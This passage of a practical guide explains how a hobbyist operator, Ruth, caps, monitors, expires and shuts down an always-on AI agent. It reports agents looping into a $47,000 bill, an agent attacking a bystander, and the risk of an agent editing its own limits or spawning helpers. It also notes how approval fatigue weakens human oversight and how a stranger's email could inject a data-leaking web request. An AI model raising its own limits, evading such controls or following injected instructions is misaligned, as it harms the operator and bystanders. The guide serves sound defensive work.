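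Mail providers also limit sending, but their limits are far too high for this purpose. According to Google's *Limits for sending and receiving emails*, a personal Gmail account can send up to 500 emails a day and a paid business account up to 2,000. A personal account that reaches the limit can send again within 1 to 24 hours. An agent sending four emails a minute would take just over two hours to reach the 500-email limit.

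Ruth's relay allows 5 emails an hour and 20 in any 24 hours. It counts each recipient as a separate email, because Gmail lets a single email go to up to 500 people. It also allows 10 GitHub posts a day and holds any email to a new recipient until Ruth approves it.

The card needs separate protection, since the agent types the card number into shops' payment pages. Ruth uses a virtual card with a limit of $25 a day. Not every issuer offers daily limits. *Spend Limits for Virtual Cards*, from the card company Privacy.com, lists limits per transaction, per month, per year or in total. Mercury's *Agent cards* describes cards for agents that only a person can create, with daily, weekly or monthly limits. Some issuers can also restrict a card by type of business. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* gives the example of an agent that books travel, whose card works only for airlines and hotels.

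A spending limit offers little protection if the agent can change it. Anthropic's listing *Privacy.com* describes a connector that lets Claude create these cards, unpause them and change their spending limits. The connector is convenient for a person who asks Claude to tidy up their cards, but an agent that shops unattended should not have it. Ruth's agent buys something once a week, so she could also do without a standing card. *AI Agent Payment Solutions in 2026, Compared*, another Privacy.com page, describes single-use cards that close after one transaction. Creating one for each purchase would take her perhaps a minute a week.

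The model account needs a spending cap too. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) retells a second-hand story about four research agents that ran for eleven days while every health check showed green. Two of them were messaging each other thousands of times a day, and nobody noticed until someone opened a bill for $47,000. That averages about $3 a minute. At that rate, a cap of $5 a day would have cut the agents off in under two minutes.

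*OpenClaw Security Hardening* suggests alerts at 50, 80 and 100 percent of the provider's limit. Ruth puts the first two in her morning summary and lets the third stop the agent. Weak evidence suggests that budgets also stop other kinds of harm. One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* reports that many of the roughly 700 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face break-in stopped at the same time, "maybe because they ran out of token budgets".

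### A check, a log and four alerts

Once an hour, the laptop sends the agent's model a simple question through the gateway. If the answer is correct, the laptop pings an outside monitoring service, which texts Ruth when the pings stop. This check covers the server, the gateway, the model subscription and the laptop. It shows only that the agent is running, which is the least informative of the three signals an operator needs.

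For the other two, Ruth relies on the relay's log. It lists the time, recipient and full text of everything that went out, and the agent cannot edit it. Card payments do not pass through the relay, so she checks those in the card company's app.

Four alerts cover the events that cannot wait for her to read the log, or that the log would not show.

| Event | Threshold | What the software does | When Ruth hears |
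|---|---|---|---|
| Too many messages | The relay refuses one because of the hourly or daily cap | Pauses the agent after 30 minutes without an answer | At once |
| A complaint | Any email to the contact address with STOP in the subject line | Pauses the agent immediately | At once |
| Unusual spending | A declined charge, or any charge over $15 | Pauses the agent after 30 minutes without an answer | At once |
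| Silence | No correct answer from the model for two hours | Nothing | At 7 a.m. |

Pausing the agent makes the relay stop sending and the laptop shut down the gateway. The first three alerts concern effects on other people or Ruth's money. The fourth can wait until morning, since an agent that has gone quiet is rarely harming anyone. Other mail to the contact address also waits until morning, because a public address attracts spam.

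### The dead man's switch

Unlike the alerts, which work only if a person or program detects an event, the dead man's switch lets the agent's access lapse unless Ruth renews it every 24 hours. It tests whether the operator is still there, while the radio rule's three-minute timer tests the control link.

At 7 a.m., the relay sends the past day's log to Ruth's phone, with a random word at the end. Typing the word renews the agent's access for 24 hours. Typing it proves that she scrolled to the bottom, but not that she read the log.

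If 24 hours pass without a renewal, the relay pauses the agent and texts her. The relay finishes sending any message it has already started, but starts no others. Waiting messages stay in the relay, even after she renews, until she releases them one by one. Otherwise, a day's worth of outdated replies could go out at once after a late renewal. If the relay finds no valid renewal date, perhaps because a file is damaged, it treats the access as expired.

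Ruth usually renews at about ten past seven. On Saturdays she sleeps until nine, so the agent is off for almost two hours. She could extend the period to 30 hours, but then a faulty agent could run a quarter longer.

An operator who does not want to build a relay can get part of the same protection from a scheduled job on the server. The job stops the gateway unless the operator has updated a certain file in the last 24 hours. The agent has to run under a separate user account that cannot change the file or the job. The script should check that the gateway has stopped, because OpenClaw treats a command to stop a service that isn't installed as a success. A script with the wrong service name could therefore report success every night while the agent keeps running.

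### Zittrain's proposal that agents should expire

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, proposed a general version of this idea before OpenClaw existed. In the podcast episode *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), he worries about agents that keep running after the people who started them have lost interest or disappeared. Someone could pay for ten years of computing in advance, or spend $500 on making a particular person miserable wherever their name appears online, and then forget the grudge. An ordinary subscription limits this, because the customer has to keep paying and the payments can be traced to them.

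Zittrain suggests that an agent should get a certain number of steps and then halt until a human revives it. His model is a safeguard from the internet's design. Data travels in packets, which routers pass from one to the next. A badly configured network could send a packet around in circles forever, so each packet carries a number called its time to live. Every router lowers the number by one, and the router that brings it to zero discards the packet. If an agent's remaining steps were public, others could be wary of one with a million left.

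A limit on steps and a limit on hours catch different faults. The agents Ash and Flux exchanged messages slowly for at least nine days. A 24-hour limit would have ended their conversation on the first day unless their owner had renewed it, while they might never have reached a generous step limit. An agent in a fast loop can do a lot of damage in 24 hours, but a step limit would soon stop it. Neither limit prevents a single step from deleting thousands of files.

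The comparison with packets is weaker on enforcement. Unlike a packet, an agent might raise its own limit by editing its settings, or start a helper agent with a higher one, so helpers would have to share the original agent's allowance. Routers also follow a common standard, but no such standard exists for agents, and an operator who runs free software can delete the limit. Companies that supply models or payment cards could refuse to serve an agent that no human had renewed recently, but they would first need a reliable way to check when it was last renewed.

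An owner can also get into the habit of reviving a stopped agent without thinking. Zittrain makes this point about permission requests in general, saying that people who want to see an app's dancing hamster will agree to anything the app requests.

Zittrain suggests capping the liability of operators who label their agents. This would give a careful hobbyist a reason to take part, though anyone whose losses exceeded the cap would bear the rest. Expiry therefore still has gaps as a legal requirement, but Ruth can adopt it as a private habit without a standard or anyone's permission, and it takes her a few minutes a day.

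### The worst case in numbers

Suppose Ruth's agent goes wrong just after she renews its access, and an accident puts her in hospital for six days, the same length of time that MJ Rathbun's operator left that agent running after its attack. The calculation leaves out the alerts, which would normally pause the agent sooner, to show what the caps and the 24-hour lapse achieve alone. Without caps, the agent can use a personal Gmail account up to Gmail's own limits and spend the $3,000 available on an ordinary credit card.

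| Controls | Most emails in six days | Most card spending in six days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | $3,000 |
| 24-hour lapse only | 500 | $3,000 |
| Caps only | 120 | $175 |
| Both | 20 | $50 |

The email totals are the daily limit times six days, which is 500 × 6 = 3,000 without the cap and 20 × 6 = 120 with it. The card's daily limit resets at midnight, so six full days can span seven dates (7 × $25 = $175), and 24 hours can span two (2 × $25 = $50).

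The lapse does not protect an uncapped card, because an agent can spend $3,000 in a minute. Over six days, the caps clearly limit the agent more than the lapse does, but the lapse matters more over a longer absence. After 30 days, caps alone would allow 600 emails, while both controls together would still allow only 20.

The bottom row assumes that Ruth stops renewing. If she is at home and types the word every morning without reading the log, the agent can send 120 emails in six days despite both controls. The table also shows only the number of emails, not how harmful each one is. Only the approval step for new recipients might stop a single very harmful email.

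### The kill path from a phone

Ruth may be on a train when an alert arrives, so every step has to work from her phone.

| Step | What Ruth does | How she knows it worked | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Abort | Sends `/stop` in the agent's chat | OpenClaw reports that the run has stopped | 30 seconds |
| 2. Stop the gateway and its scheduled jobs | Runs a saved command through a remote login app | A status check shows nothing running | 2 minutes |
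| 3. Revoke keys | Pauses the card, then cancels the GitHub, mail and model keys | Each provider's page shows the change | 5 minutes |
| 4. Withdraw output | Saves copies, then removes posts, cancels orders and asks for refunds | The post is gone when she is logged out | Within the hour |
| 5. Tell those affected | Sends a prepared message from her own address | Somebody replies | The same day |

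She does not wait for one step to succeed before trying the next. If she gets no report within a few seconds of sending `/stop`, she moves on to the gateway. If the agent is spending money, she pauses the card first, which takes one tap in Privacy.com's app. If the remote login fails, she can switch off the server on the hosting company's website.

Before she starts the gateway again, Ruth has to disable the scheduled job that caused the trouble, since the schedule survives a restart.

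In the third step, Ruth revokes the old keys without creating new ones. For a stolen key, *OpenClaw Security Hardening* recommends creating a new key, installing it, restarting the agent and only then revoking the old one. This keeps the agent working, but a thief can use the old key in the meantime. Ruth can do without her agent for a day, so she has no reason to delay revoking the keys.

An operator in a hurry can easily lose evidence. *Agent Incident Runbook*, a small operator's checklist, puts saving evidence right after stopping the agent and before any repairs, except that leaked passwords and keys should be replaced first. On a phone, saving evidence mostly means taking screenshots, since the relay keeps its own log of what went out.

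For the last step, Ruth keeps an apology ready, with blanks for the details, so she won't have to write one while still upset about the incident.

### OpenClaw's own incident runbook

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* also sets out a procedure, with four stages: contain, rotate, audit and collect. To contain the incident, the operator stops the gateway, closes it to connections from other machines, and restricts who can message the agent. Rotating means replacing the gateway's passwords, the secrets on any device that can reach it, and the keys for chat apps and models. In the audit, the operator reads the logs and transcripts, looks for recent changes that widened access, and runs OpenClaw's security check. Finally, the operator collects material for a report, including "what the attacker sent and what the agent did".

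That last item shows that the procedure is meant for a break-in. In that case it is better than Ruth's kill path, which has no steps for replacing the gateway's own passwords or checking its settings, so she should add them.

But most of the agents that harmed people in 2026 did so without an attacker. Closing the gateway to outsiders would not have protected Summer Yue's inbox or Chris Boyd's contacts. The procedure also has no step for disabling scheduled jobs, withdrawing what the agent published or telling other people what happened. *Agent Incident Runbook* covers scheduled jobs and published material, but not telling the people affected. Both documents probably leave this out because they are mainly about repairing the operator's own system.

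By default, OpenClaw's gateway keeps its logs in `/tmp`, a folder for temporary files that many Linux systems clear when they restart. If Ruth switches off the server in an emergency, she may erase the gateway's log of what went wrong. She can avoid this by changing the log's location before launch.

### What a test of kill switches found

Published tests of kill switches for small agents are rare and modest. Hemingway tried four controls on a simulated agent: a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause that waits for human approval, and a detector for repeated patterns. No real money was at stake, and Hemingway discloses that AI helped write the code.

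The test agent calls a pretend paid tool five times a second and never stops on its own. In the first experiment, Hemingway adds two ways to stop it. One is a limit of 50 steps, which ends the loop after about ten seconds. The other is a flag outside the agent's code. The agent checks the flag before every step and stops if someone has set it to "on".

The demonstration works, but its kill switch has two weaknesses. First, the agent keeps running if the flag is missing, even though Hemingway recommends controls that fail closed, meaning that they stop the agent when something is wrong with the control itself. Second, the flag is stored in an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts. Nobody can normally change it from outside while the program is running, so an operator could not use it to stop a loop already under way. Hemingway's comments in the code suggest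 keeping the flag in a separate database for real use.

The step limit has neither problem and takes effect without anyone pressing anything, which is another reason to set caps first and treat the switch as a backup. The experiment cannot show how well a switch works against a real model with real tools, so Ruth has to test her own.

### A monthly drill and a one-page form

On the first Saturday of each month, Ruth raises the hourly cap and runs the stop test with numbered messages. She leaves home, starts a timer and carries out the first three steps of the kill path on her phone over mobile data. Her targets for these steps total seven and a half minutes. She writes down the time of each step, then lowers the cap again.

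Speed is secondary in this drill, because the caps would let through no more than five emails during a delay of a few minutes. The drill is more likely to reveal an expired login, a renamed service or a button that has moved. Every third month she also restores a backup, and deliberately skips a renewal to check that the relay refuses to send anything after 24 hours. *OpenClaw Security Hardening* recommends another monthly task, listing every device paired with the gateway and removing any she doesn't recognise.

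After a real incident, or a drill that fails, she fills in one page:

- What happened, in two sentences
- When it began, when she knew, when she decided to stop the agent, and when it stopped
- Who noticed first
- Which accounts, people and sums of money it affected
- What she withdrew or repaired, and what she could not
- Whom she told, and when
- Which limit or permission would have prevented it
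- What she changed, by what date, and how she tested the change

Several of these lines follow the incident note in *Agent Incident Runbook*, which also has a good rule for the last line: "If the fix is only a prompt, the incident is not closed."

### How well people supervise

Under the plan, Ruth has to read a log and answer approval requests, and people are bad at this kind of work. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. The volunteers missed more jumps after the first half hour.

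Data on AI agents support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines "approval fatigue" as clicking "approve" so often that you stop paying attention. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

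In an experiment described in the same post, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

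Anthropic was promoting auto mode. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Ruth would probably look harder at a charge to her own card. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Even if Ruth caught dangerous requests three times as often as they did, she would still miss more than half.

The figures also show that a tired reviewer adds little to an automatic check. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

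People do better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. Reviewing the day's log once is more like reading a plan than clicking through 50 requests, so there is reason to hope Ruth will pay attention to it.

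Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. The share of turns that users interrupt also rises with experience, from 5 to about 9 percent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users keep watching and step in when necessary. That may be true of programmers at their desks, but an always-on personal agent also runs while its owner is asleep and can't interrupt it.

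Ruth therefore has to save approvals for the few actions that she cannot undo. Anthropic used Claude to estimate that 0.8 percent of the actions in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible. About half of the sample was programming work, so an agent that writes emails may have a higher share. If Ruth's agent takes 200 actions a day and matches the average, she will have one or two to approve. For everything else, she relies on the caps, which work equally well no matter how many requests the agent makes.

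### Interrupted work and the burden on a hobbyist

Automatic stops can interrupt useful work. If the agent is inviting 12 people to a meeting, the cap of five invitations an hour means the last two go out more than two hours after the first. If Ruth's access renewal lapses in between, some people hear about the meeting and others don't. She can avoid most such problems by approving the whole batch before it starts or by raising the cap for a day. She should not give the agent a task where a delay could hurt somebody, such as reminding her father to take his medicine, which an ordinary alarm clock does better.

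The plan also takes time. Building the relay and setting up the accounts might take Ruth 12 hours. Checking for three minutes every morning takes about 18 hours a year, and a 20-minute monthly drill adds four. The total is 34 hours in the first year and 22 in each later year, before any incidents. The agent is still worth having if it saves her ten minutes a day, or 61 hours a year. If it saves only five minutes a day, she loses time in the first year and gains very little afterwards.

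These are rough guesses, but every operator can make the same comparison. Someone who finds that supervision takes more time than the agent saves has good reason to give the agent less access or use an ordinary chatbot instead. Skipping the supervision would also save time, but the people the agent writes to would bear the risk.

### The case for not running one at all

Some security writers think no plan is good enough. The Shamblog quotes Dania Durnas of the company Aikido Security, whose guide to running OpenClaw safely begins "Step 1: Don't use it". Durnas argues that removing OpenClaw's powers makes it safer, but that an operator who does so has only "rebuilt ChatGPT with extra steps".

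For an agent with full access to its owner's accounts, this seems right. Nothing in Ruth's plan would make such an agent safe, which is why hers has separate accounts and no passwords. Her agent can still answer a bug report while she is teaching, which a chatbot in a browser tab can't do. Whether that is worth the remaining risk depends on how bad a single mistake could be. For questions about a small program, the worst likely result is an embarrassing email. An agent that answers a therapist's patients could do serious harm with one message, so the therapist should follow Durnas's advice.

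So should anyone who already knows they won't read the log. Nick LeCompte, a commenter on Shambaugh's blog, complained that when an agent hurts a bystander, its owner can at best edit a personality file "and hope it happens less often". The caps, the revocable keys and the lapse give Ruth better options, but only if she keeps them working.

### A smaller plan for a read-only agent

Many people want only an agent that reads their calendar and mail and sends them a summary each morning. This agent needs far fewer safeguards. It has no payment card and sends nothing to strangers, so its owner can skip the message caps, contact address, approval step and prepared apology, and will have nothing to withdraw after an incident. Backups also matter less, because the agent cannot change the originals.

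The remaining parts of the plan are a spending cap on the model account, a read-only login, and a way to cancel that login from a phone. Renewal every 30 days is frequent enough, since its main purpose is to stop a forgotten agent from reading its owner's mail for years. Once a month, the owner can test the shutdown by cancelling the login, checking that the next summary does not arrive, and reconnecting the agent.

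However, the agent must be truly read-only. If it can also open web pages, a stranger's email might trick it into visiting a web address containing private text from the inbox, which would send that text to whoever runs the site. An agent that reads private mail should therefore have no web access and should send output only to the chat with its owner.
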